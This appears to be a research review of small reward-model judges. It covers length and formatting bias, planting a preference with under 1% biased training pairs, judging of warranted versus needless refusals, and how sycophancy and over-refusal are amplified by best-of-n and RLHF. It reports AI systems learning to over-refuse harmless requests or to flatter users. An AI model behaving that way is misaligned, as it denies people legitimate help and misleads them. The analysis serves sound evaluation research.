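Across the answers in RewardBench 2, all five judges' scores correlate positively with length, which seems to contradict the finding that four of them penalise padding. The rank correlation is 0.61 for DeBERTa, 0.47 for the 0.6B Qwen3 judge, 0.37 for the AllenAI judge, 0.30 for the 8B Qwen3 judge and 0.27 for the 8B Skywork Llama judge.

These figures pool answers to different prompts. Suppose a judge gives high scores to essays and low scores to one-line replies to trivia questions, but its scores don't depend on length among answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation between length and score will be positive, even though length never affects which answer to a prompt wins. Best-of-n selection and pairwise judging both compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is more relevant.

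Fein and colleagues measured this too, using 64 answers from a 1B Llama model to each prompt. These are the average correlations between score and length:

| Judge | General prompts | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 0.4B | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 8B | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | −0.061 | +0.030 |

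On general prompts, the correlation between length and the 0.6B judge's scores is 0.088, so length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those scores. The 8B Qwen3 judge is barely different. Answers to the same prompt probably vary less in length when they all come from one model, so length could matter more when a judge compares answers from different models.

In the same experiment, length explained little of the tiny DeBERTa judge's failure, which came mainly from its inability to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. When each judge picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, DeBERTa's choice was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the 0.6B Qwen3 judge and 71.9% for the 8B one. Removing a length-related direction from DeBERTa's hidden states brought its correlation with length almost to zero, but raised its accuracy only to 36.4%.

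The position of the right answer also seems to affect the smaller Qwen3 judge more than the larger one. Fein and colleagues gave the judges multiple-choice questions and moved the right option across positions A to D. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 17.2 points for the 0.6B judge and 7.8 for the 8B one. The smaller judge also varied more on two other sets of questions, but on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the standard deviation was 2 points or less for both judges.

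Scores also correlated with how typical an answer's wording was of a particular language model. For one Qwen chat model, the correlation was 0.37 with the 0.6B judge and 0.24 with the 8B judge. Across ten language models, the two judges differed much less, with average absolute correlations of 0.12 and 0.09.

### Do people share these preferences?

A preference for long or formatted answers is a fault only if the people whom the judge stands in for don't share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed the same pairs of answers to people and to judges. They studied five features:

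- **Length**: more words for the same content.
- **Structure**: lists instead of prose.
- **Jargon**: technical terms where plain ones would do.
- **Sycophancy**: agreeing with the user and validating their views.
- **Vagueness**: many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

GPT-4o made the pairs with the double-rewriting method from *RATE*, strengthening one feature of an answer and then weakening it again. Each feature had 100 questions, and three people judged each pair. The judge models were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial models that gave verdicts as text.

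The judges preferred the version with the stronger feature in more than 60% of cases. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases on average across the five features, and in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time.

For structure, however, people shared the reward models' preference. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often, with only 12.6% disagreement. A strong preference for lists can therefore accurately predict what people want, at least for short questions like these.

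Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two answers with the verdict. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked these features while the reward model clearly favoured them.

The human verdicts are noisy, especially on length. The reported agreement between annotators counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, so the annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Some of the disagreement between judges and people on length must come from this noise. The votes on vagueness were more consistent, but three of the researchers cast them because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

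Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the pairs used to train all four reward models. When only one answer was structured, the annotator chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the annotator chose it 54.4% of the time. The preference for length is harder to explain, because length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training pairs as in the test pairs, where people usually chose the shorter version. The reward models may have learned to favour length from their base models, or from features that tend to accompany it, such as lists.

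The published figures are averages over the four reward models, so they don't show whether the 2B judge was more easily swayed than the 27B one.

### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting more strictly. They collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold text or emoji, removed only the pattern, and had judges compare the two versions. A judge unaffected by formatting would choose the formatted version half the time. Of six open judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, five chose the version with bold text in 77.5% to 99% of pairs. For emoji, judges chose the formatted version in 15% to 97% of pairs.

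One of these judges, trained on the RLHFlow collection, chose the response with bold text in 95.5% of pairs and the response with emoji in only 15%. In that collection, bold text is slightly more common in preferred answers (2.4% against 1.7%), while emoji are slightly more common in rejected ones (0.61% against 0.49%). Even these small imbalances seem to have determined the direction of the judge's bias.

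The 95.5% win rate shows a consistent preference for bold text, but not how large a difference in content that preference could outweigh. The two answers are otherwise identical, so even a small positive weight on bold text decides the comparison. The same caution applies to the 60.1% and 89.5% in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

Zhang and colleagues then created these preferences deliberately. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted every pair that contained the pattern in question, and added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beat the plain version. They trained an 8B Llama judge on each mixture:

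| Biased pairs added | Chooses bold text, % | Chooses lists, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The original collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. Each figure comes from 200 test pairs and has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so chance could explain the effect of 0.14% on bold text but not the effect on lists. The experiment covered only bold text and lists. The emoji results describe preferences that existing judges already had.

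The two-cue illustration helps explain why so few pairs are enough. A cue's weight depends on how reliably it predicts the winner in pairs where the answers differ on that cue, and pairs without the cue provide no evidence about it. The added pairs were the only ones with formatting, and the formatted answer won every time. The two answers in each of these pairs were otherwise the same, so the judge could learn to predict the winner only from the formatting. In an ordinary dataset, other formatted pairs would provide some evidence against favoring formatting.

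This experiment did not include a tiny judge trained on the same mixtures. The explanation doesn't depend on the judge being small, though a small one would have less evidence about content to weigh against the new preference. Deleting formatted answers also has drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of the data, and accuracy on harder chat fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

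### When people reject the longer answer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested judges on real disagreements between form and human preference. They selected votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, in which people had rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much formatting. They also ran RM-Bench's Hard condition and JudgeBiasBench. The latter, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced, alters human-annotated pairs by changing features that are irrelevant to the task, such as length, attractive formatting or citations, while preserving quality. These are the accuracies before any correction, in per cent:

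| Judge | RM-Bench Hard | Arena votes against form | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3, 1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| GRM Llama, 3B | 48.9 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 44.6 | 20.3 | 63.2 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 58.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| GRM Llama, 8B | 50.9 | 34.1 | 70.1 |

The 1.7B judge is the best of the five on two of the tests but almost the worst on the Arena votes, where it agrees with the human vote on less than a quarter of pairs. These judges differ in training data as well as size, but parameter count clearly doesn't determine how much length and formatting sway them.

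The scores on the Arena votes are low partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Suppose the longer answer is better 65% of the time and voters recognise the better answer 75% of the time. The shorter answer would then be better in only 62% of the pairs where it won the vote, so a perfect judge would score 62% on those pairs. A score of 22.9% is still far below that, and below the 50% that a judge choosing at random would get.

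The 1.7B judge may score 60.0% on RM-Bench but 22.9% on the Arena votes because the difference in content can be harder to notice in Arena conversations. In RM-Bench's Hard condition the more elaborate answer is always wrong, but in an Arena conversation both answers may be accurate, and one may simply be more to the point. A judge that detects only a faint difference in content chooses by form, as the tiny judge does in the illustration.

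### When length carries information

A longer answer is often better because it contains more. If a user asks for the causes of a war, an answer that explains four will usually be longer than one that explains two, and a judge should prefer it. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence from judges that mark answers against written criteria. In one set, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the total weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward leaving something out did not tend to be longer.

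Treating every correlation with length as an error can make a judge worse. Lamparth and colleagues report results by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two ways of suppressing length bias: balancing the training data by length and separating length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

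For this reason, Fein and colleagues require only that length make no difference when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never leads a judge to prefer a wrong answer. A judge's performance on this standard can differ widely from what its simple correlation with length would suggest. The AllenAI judge has the highest pooled correlation with length of the three 8B judges, yet it penalises padded solutions more than any other judge in the study.

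The distinction may also explain why the 0.6B Qwen3 judge favours elaborate answers in RM-Bench but marks down padded mathematics. RM-Bench's elaborate answers add detail, whereas the padded solutions spread the same reasoning over more words. Fein and colleagues say the newer judges prefer information density to correctness. Such a judge could reward extra facts and penalise repetition even if it cannot tell whether the facts are true.

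## Can it tell a warranted refusal from a needless one?

Sometimes the best response is a refusal. A model should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour, but it should explain how to kill a Python process, which is harmless despite the violent wording. A judge therefore has three increasingly difficult tasks. It has to recognise that a response is a refusal, decide whether the request warranted one, and decide whether a refusal that explains itself or offers partial help is better than a flat one. Refusals are usually much shorter than the answers they replace, so a judge's preference for shorter or longer responses can easily be mistaken for a bias for or against refusals.

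Detecting a refusal hardly needs a model. *Patterning in Practice* found refusals in a large preference dataset by searching for phrases such as "I cannot help" and "I must decline". This search misses unusual wordings and wrongly flags responses that open with a refusal and then help, but the phrases are regular enough that even a tiny judge should be able to learn them. Deciding whether the request deserved a refusal is a separate task, and benchmark scores often combine the two.

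### What a judge scores by always preferring the refusal

The safety section of RewardBench has 740 pairs in five subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 154 | Refusal |
| XSTest, safe prompts with alarming words | 250 | Answer |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless reply |

If we count the harmless replies as refusals, a judge that always prefers the refusal, whatever the request, is right on 490 of the 740 pairs, or 66.2%. This makes the usual 50% baseline misleading. Jayarao and colleagues' prompted 0.6B model scored 58% at best, which is worse than always preferring the refusal.

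The safety averages published by Lambert and colleagues in 2024 swap the weights of the two XSTest subsets, as recalculating them from the subset scores shows. With the weights swapped, a judge that always prefers the refusal scores 79.2%, so that is the baseline for the published averages. The averages below use the correct subset sizes.

RewardBench 2 can't show whether a judge favors refusals too readily. For each of its 450 safety prompts, Malik and colleagues set one refusal against three responses that comply, and the refusal is always the right choice, so a judge that always picked it would score close to 100%. The trained 0.6B Qwen3 judge scored 84.4%, which shows that it usually prefers refusals on these prompts, but not that it would prefer an answer to a harmless request. Whether to refuse is also debatable for some of the prompts. In one, the user asks for a guide to building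 a homemade tattoo gun, and the preferred response is a refusal based on the risk of infection and scarring.

### Judges under two billion parameters

Lambert and colleagues' results by subset include several tiny judges. The two XSTest subsets are the most useful because both contain prompts that sound dangerous, but the prompts are actually dangerous in only one. The table's fourth column is the sum of the two XSTest scores minus 100. A perfect judge would score 100, and a judge that ignored the request and considered only whether the response was a refusal would score about zero, however strongly it favored or disfavored refusals.

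| Judge | Refusal preferred, unsafe prompts, % | Answer preferred, safe prompts, % | Sum minus 100 | Whole section, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, 0.4B | 36.4 | 95.2 | 31.6 | 47.7 |
| Better-PairRM, 0.4B | 96.8 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| DeBERTa, 0.4B | 76.6 | 83.2 | 59.8 | 75.9 |
| Qwen1.5, 0.5B | 87.0 | 16.8 | 3.8 | 57.0 |
| SteamSHP, 0.8B | 17.5 | 89.2 | 6.7 | 37.4 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia, 1.4B | 86.4 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
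| StableLM 2 Zephyr, 1.6B | 59.1 | 74.4 | 33.5 | 60.3 |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8B | 70.8 | 30.4 | 1.2 | 48.4 |
| ArmoRM, 8B (for comparison) | 100.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 90.5 |

Six of the eight tiny judges score below 66.2% on the whole section. PairRM and SteamSHP score answers above refusals for almost any prompt, while the smallest Qwen model makes the opposite error, scoring the refusal higher on 83% of harmless prompts. Better-PairRM, a retrained version of PairRM, comes close to the 8B judge, so 400 million parameters are enough to do well on this test.

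The Qwen models are chat models with no training as judges. Lambert and colleagues scored each response by adding up, over all its tokens, how much more probable the chat model makes each token than the base model does. Such totals can favour short texts, and the 0.5B model's other results suggest that this happened here. It scored the better answer higher in only 9% of the 100 chat pairs of GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca, but in 65.3% of 95 pairs from two models whose answers have similar average lengths. It may therefore appear to favour refusals mostly because they are short.

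The same family gives a rough idea of the effect of size. The sum minus 100 is 5.8 for the 4B model, 21.7 for the 7B, 22.1 for the 14B and 18.0 for the 72B. With this many prompts, the standard error is about four points, so the models up to 4B show no clear sign of taking the request into account, and those of 7B and above show some. But the 0.4B DeBERTa judge does far better than the 72B model, so a judge's training and the way its score is read matter more here than its size.

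Even a high figure doesn't prove that a judge can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the refusals in the two XSTest subsets may differ. When no model refused a safe prompt, Lambert and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." A judge that gave this sentence low scores and longer refusals high scores could do well on both subsets without using the prompts. DeBERTa, which gives padded answers much higher scores, might be such a judge. Showing a judge the same refusal after a harmful request and after a harmless one would be a cleaner test.

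### Partial and explained refusals

The Do Not Answer subset comes closest to testing the third task. The preferred reply only has to be harmless, so it may engage with the question. The rejected reply was labelled harmful in the dataset. DeBERTa is right on 99% of the offensive requests but only 40.4% of these pairs, and Better-PairRM falls from 94% to 52.9%. Much larger judges also struggle with these pairs. A GPT-4 model scored 97% on the offensive requests and 61% here. Disputable labels may explain part of the drop, but recognising stock refusals evidently helps less when the better reply is not a plain refusal.

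RewardBench otherwise avoids cases between clear refusal and full compliance, though a judge in everyday use has to score many of them. Lambert and colleagues told the people checking the data not to accept refusals as preferred responses outside the safety section. They also removed a pair in which the user asked the model to play a doctor and diagnose severe abdominal pain. The preferred response began by saying that it came from an AI with no medical licence, then offered five suggestions, while the rejected one went straight to recommendations.

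Model judges can also value refusals differently from people. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared votes from Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of GPT-4o and a 70B Llama model. The two models rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than users did, but not refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data. Both models are far larger than tiny judges, and PairRM's results suggest that a tiny judge might well rate refusals less favourably than people do.

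### Refusals in the preference data

A judge learns its attitude to refusals from its training pairs. *Patterning in Practice* counted refusals in 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference collection:

| Which response refuses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 68,510 |
| Only the preferred one | 2,384 |
| Only the rejected one | 3,466 |
| Both | 148 |

About 8% of the pairs contain a refusal. When exactly one response refuses, the refusal loses 59% of the time. The two-cue calculation used earlier for length would give refusal phrases a negative weight of magnitude ln(3,466 / 2,384) = 0.37. A judge that learned only this cue would rate the compliant response higher even when the request is harmful.

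The 9B Gemma judge trained on these pairs clearly learned more, though it still leaned towards refusal. On RM-Bench, when both responses had the same style, it preferred the refusal for 98.6% of harmful requests and the answer for 92.2% of harmless ones. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, it still chose correctly for 96.9% of harmful requests but for only 74.9% of harmless ones, so elaborate needless refusals misled it much more often than elaborate harmful answers.

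Length and refusal are hard to separate in these data. In 2,112 of the 3,466 pairs with a rejected refusal, the preferred response is more than twice as long as the refusal. A judge trained on such pairs learns to prefer longer responses as well as to reject needless refusals.

*Patterning in Practice* shows what can go wrong when developers try to remove only the second lesson. The study reweighted every pair to make the judge rely less on length and formatting, then retrained the judge. The 2,112 pairs received an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 across the whole collection. The weight was negative for 27% of them, and the study swapped the labels on those pairs, which trained the judge to prefer the short refusal.

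The retrained judge favoured refusals too often. On harmless requests where the helpful answer had the more elaborate style, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. With matched styles, it fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. Restoring the normal weight of those 2,112 pairs, less than 3% of the data, recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on pairs where style favours the wrong response. Developers who filter out pairs with large differences in length could easily discard these examples, which account for much of the judge's ability to reject needless refusals.

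Filtering preference data can also make a judge less likely to prefer a warranted refusal. The 7B chat models Zephyr alpha and Zephyr beta differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, and Lambert and colleagues link the gap in their safety scores to the removal of refusals. Used as judges, alpha prefers the refusal for 79.2% of unsafe XSTest prompts and beta for 61.7%. On safe prompts, alpha prefers the answer that complies 96.8% of the time and beta 97.6%.

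### When the documents lack the answer

A refusal can also be right because the model doesn't have the information. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents and asks a model to answer from them. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model should say so. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, tested judges on both situations with ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 response pairs. These are the results for reward models, where guessing would score 50% in each column:

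| Judge | Answer preferred, documents contain it, % | Refusal preferred, documents lack it, % | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 78.8 | 12.4 | −8.8 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 92.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 84.4 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Skywork Gemma, 27B | 88.8 | 23.2 | 12.0 |
| RAGferee Qwen, 7B | 92.8 | 66.4 | 59.2 |
| RAGferee Mistral, 12B | 92.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 |
| RAGferee Mistral, 24B | 92.4 | 81.6 | 74.0 |

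The 8B Skywork judge, from an older series than the Qwen3 judges, prefers an answer to a refusal about equally often whether or not the documents support an answer. Yet the first release of the same judge scored 93.3% on RewardBench 2's safety prompts. Evidently, a judge can prefer refusals of harmful requests without also preferring an honest statement that the documents don't contain the answer.

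Coman and colleagues' own judges do much better after training on only 4,000 pairs. In about a tenth of these pairs, the documents did not contain the answer. To make these cases difficult, the researchers chose questions for which the system had found related passages but at least one passage needed for the answer was missing. The preferred response acknowledged the gap, and the rejected one tried to answer anyway. When the researchers left the documents out of the training, the 7B judge's accuracy across the whole benchmark fell from 70.0% to 52.3%.

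No judge in these tests has fewer than 7 billion parameters. A tiny judge would have to compare the question with several documents and notice what is missing, which is much harder than recognising a refusal. The results for larger judges suggest that ordinary preference training would not teach it to do this.

### How a judge's taste for refusals reaches the policy

A policy that rarely refuses can still refuse often after best-of-n sampling if the judge scores refusals higher than answers. Suppose a policy refuses a certain harmless question 5% of the time. If it writes 16 responses, the chance that at least one is a refusal is 1 − 0.95^16 = 56%. A judge that always scores refusals higher would pick a refusal whenever there is one, so best-of-16 would raise the refusal rate from 5% to 56%. On harmful requests, a judge that always scores answers higher would raise the rate of compliance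 in the same way.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Suppose every refusal scores Δ higher than every answer, and training subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original policy. The policy that maximises the resulting total multiplies the original odds of refusing by e^(Δ/β). With β = 0.05 and a score difference of only 0.2, the odds rise about 55-fold, and a refusal rate of 5% becomes 74%.

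There is evidence of this from large models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) explains that an earlier Anthropic assistant was often evasive because the crowdworkers whose preferences trained its judge had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. That case doesn't show what a tiny judge would do, but the calculations above apply to a judge of any size.

Developers can also use a separate model to judge harm. Lambert and colleagues describe systems in which a small model permits or blocks each output of a larger one. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, has a one-billion-parameter version. But a model trained to detect harm can be poor at judging refusals. A 7B model from the Beaver project, trained to score how harmful a response is, preferred the refusal for 99.4% of unsafe XSTest prompts but preferred the answer for only 35.2% of safe ones.

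Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary use, so even a fairly accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest, about 84% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

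## Does it reward politeness and agreement over being right?

An answer can please a user by being courteous, by praising them or by agreeing with them, whether or not it is right. Researchers call flattery and excessive agreement *sycophancy*. A judge needs more information to notice some of these cues than others:

| Cue | Example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous wording | "Thank you for asking" | The answer |
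| Praise of the user | "What a thoughtful question" | The answer |
| Agreement with an opinion | The user prefers city life, and the answer recommends it | The answer and the prompt |
| Agreement with a false claim | The user thinks that muscle turns into fat, and the answer confirms it | The answer, the prompt and the facts |

A tiny judge should be able to learn to detect courtesy and praise as easily as length. Many cases of agreement are also easy to spot, because the answer opens with "You're right" or repeats the user's words. Distinguishing agreement with a true claim from agreement with a false one is harder because it requires knowing whether the claim is true, so a judge with little factual knowledge would have to treat the two alike.

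### Courteous and warm wording

Changing an answer's tone without changing its content is difficult. In one of Reber and colleagues' double rewrites, a language model made a mildly favourable film review negative and then positive again. The final version praised the story as masterful, although the original had called it a jumble. A judge that scored the original and final versions differently might be responding to the reviewer's opinion of the film rather than to the tone.

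Questions with a fixed answer avoid some of this difficulty. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) changes the sentiment of an answer to a multiple-choice question but keeps the chosen option, and human raters saw no measurable change in quality. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses automated rewriting to test for 12 biases, including sentiment. Both tests are designed for generative judges.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared warm and cold wording in answers that took the same stance. GPT-4o answered 24 prompts about values, then rewrote the answers in 16 combinations of four style choices: warm or cold, long or short, confident or hesitant, and easy or hard to read. The judges were two reward models with 8 billion parameters and four generative judges, two of them open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Without information about the user, the judges tended to choose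 the cold, formal version, and this preference was statistically significant for some of them. This is evidence against a general preference for warmth, but not against a preference for politeness, because formal wording can still be courteous.

The evidence on tiny judges is correlational. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models with one billion parameters on two collections of human preferences. The answers in PRISM come from 21 language models, while those in Community Alignment all come from one 70B Llama model. The researchers measured how much probability the judges gave to the human choice on pairs from users left out of their training. They then fitted a separate model to predict that probability from the differences between the two answers. These are the average contributions of four groups of features to its predictions:

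| Feature group | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Politeness contributed about a seventh as much as length and complexity on PRISM, and about a third as much on Community Alignment. A smaller repeat on PRISM with 3B judges led to the same conclusions.

These averages cover all pairs, so a feature that rarely differs between two answers gets a low average even if it strongly affects the verdict when it does differ. This is a serious limitation for measuring politeness, because chat models are almost always polite. Based on these averages, politeness seems to decide few of a tiny judge's verdicts on ordinary answers, but the judge might still favour a courteous rewrite of a wrong answer.

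None of these experiments isolates praise of the user. The pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* come close, but their sycophantic answers both validate the user's views and agree with them.

### Agreement with an opinion

When a question has no right answer, siding with the user isn't necessarily a fault. Ghate and colleagues tested whether judges can do this when asked. They gave each judge a profile of the user's values, based on responses to the World Values Survey, along with the user's preferred style, and asked it to choose the answer that user would prefer.

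The best judges chose correctly in at most 75% of cases when given the full profile, which included about 200 statements of values, and in more than 99% when given only the relevant statements. Large judges can therefore match an answer to an opinion, but they have trouble finding the relevant opinion in a long description.

Style also tended to outweigh opinion. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other the preferred style, and the judges had no instructions about which mattered more. All six chose the answer in the preferred style more often, by an average margin of 33 percentage points. The reward model built on the 8B Qwen3 model had the widest margin, at 47 points. The judges' own biases may contribute to this. Without a profile, they generally favoured answers that gave God little importance, so an answer that agrees with a religious user starts at a disadvantage.

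Some evidence suggests that tiny judges can even lean against agreement. Verhoeven and colleagues measured, among other features, whether an answer accepts the user's framing without question. In both collections, their 1B judges were markedly worse at predicting the human choice when only the preferred answer did this, so they evidently gave such answers less credit than the people who chose them did. However, another language model labelled the framing, and the analysis doesn't establish that the framing itself caused the errors.

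### When the user suggests an answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. It also found that judges often preferred an answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. This can be reasonable for a judge that doesn't know the answer, because the user's opinion is then evidence.

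Fein and colleagues designed their test to exclude such cases. They took multiple-choice questions on school mathematics, academic knowledge, general knowledge and various reasoning tasks. For each judge, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct option highest. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and recorded how often the judge sided with the user. Siding with a wrong suggestion is *regressive sycophancy*, and siding with a right one is *progressive sycophancy*.

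| Judge | Sides with a wrong suggestion, % | Sides with a right suggestion, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 0.4B | 63.3 | 60.2 | −3.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 40.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 72.2 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 58.5 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 41.3 |

A perfect judge would score 0% and 100%. A judge that always agreed with the user would score 100% in both columns, so the difference between the columns helps separate discernment from agreeableness. DeBERTa shows no discernment. Of the two Qwen3 judges, which share their training data, the larger leads by 31 points.

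A larger judge isn't necessarily better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since the AllenAI judge's difference is almost the same as the 0.6B judge's. The AllenAI judge accepts most wrong suggestions but almost never rejects a right one, while the 0.6B judge makes both kinds of error. Which judge is better therefore depends on how often users' suggestions are right. If half are right, each judge can be correct on at most about 71% of the questions. If 80% are right, the limit is 88% for the AllenAI judge and 79% for the 0.6B judge. If only 20% are right, it is 53% for the AllenAI judge and 62% for the 0.6B judge. Without any suggestion, both judges answered all of their questions correctly.

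The right-suggestion column also shows how unstable the smallest judges are. Here the user endorses an answer the judge already preferred, so the suggestion should not change its choice. Yet DeBERTa did not side with the user in about 40% of these cases, the 0.6B judge in 16%, and the 8B Qwen3 judge in 4%.

The judge probably got some of these questions right at first by luck. If a judge recognises the correct answer to 20% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, half of its correct answers will be guesses. The filter is therefore less effective for weak judges, and part of their regressive sycophancy may come from abandoning lucky guesses rather than answers they could recognise as correct.

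Another of Fein and colleagues' results gives a more direct comparison. They also measured how often a judge that had originally chosen a *wrong* answer accepted a right suggestion. In both columns for each subject below, the user contradicts the judge's first choice:

| Judge | Mathematics, accepts wrong suggestion, % | Mathematics, accepts right suggestion, % | Academic knowledge, accepts wrong suggestion, % | Academic knowledge, accepts right suggestion, % |
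|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 0.4B | 86.9 | 61.1 | 55.3 | 27.8 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 0.6B | 59.6 | 69.1 | 34.6 | 35.5 |
| Skywork Qwen3, 8B | 25.2 | 35.3 | 21.9 | 45.2 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 51.0 | 50.2 | 23.9 | 43.4 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 75.6 | 96.3 | 50.0 | 82.6 |

On academic knowledge, the 0.6B judge changed its verdict about equally often for right and wrong suggestions, while the 8B Qwen3 judge was twice as likely to accept a right suggestion as a wrong one. In mathematics, both judges favoured right suggestions by about 10 points, and the larger judge differed mainly in changing its verdict less often. The questions a judge first got right may be easier than those it got wrong, so the columns aren't perfectly matched. Still, the 0.6B judge's 41-point difference in the earlier table seems to come largely from sticking to its first choice, with little ability to tell a good correction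 from a bad one.

The AllenAI judge looks better in this comparison. It accepts many wrong suggestions, but it also accepts right ones far more often than the other judges do. DeBERTa accepts wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and it isn't clear why.

The wording of the test makes agreement easy to detect. The user writes "I think the answer is" followed by an option, and the agreeing response repeats that option, so a judge can favour agreement just by rewarding repeated words. Judging whether the agreement is justified is harder, and the judges' hidden states contain only a weak signal of whether it is. Linear classifiers separated regressive from progressive cases with scores between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five judges, where 0.5 is chance. This may help explain why Fein and colleagues' linear correction couldn't reduce harmful agreement without side effects such as reducing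 helpful agreement too.

### When a judge's scores make agreement more common

A judge that sometimes favours agreement doesn't necessarily make a policy more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it does. They consider prompts that contain a false belief, and divide the policy's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The *reward tilt* for a prompt is the difference between their average scores:

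tilt = average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers

If the tilt is positive, a small amount of reinforcement learning makes agreement more common. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that agree with the false belief before training, and let β be the multiplier on the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this multiplier.) As long as the training changes the policy only slightly:

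change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × tilt / β

Suppose the policy agrees 30% of the time, the tilt is 0.01 and β is 0.05. Agreement then rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.042, from 30% to about 34%. If the policy almost never agrees with the false belief before training, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and light training has almost no effect, so a policy that reliably gives the correct facts is partly protected from a biased judge.

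Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. For example, half of a policy's answers might agree with the user and all score 1. If nine in ten of the correcting answers score 0 and the rest score 5, correcting answers average 0.5. The tilt is positive, and best-of-2 selection raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 70%. But with 16 candidates, at least one is often a correction that scores 5, and the rate falls to 44%. The reverse can also happen if a few agreeing answers get exceptionally high scores.

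Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to the annotators. They take pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that an annotator prefers the answer that agrees. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators exactly and the judge learns their preferences perfectly, the tilt is positive whenever this average is positive.

A simple majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive tilt toward it. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat a correction three times out of four, while the other 20% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 60% of pairs, but the average log-odds is 0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.04, so the tilt is slightly negative.

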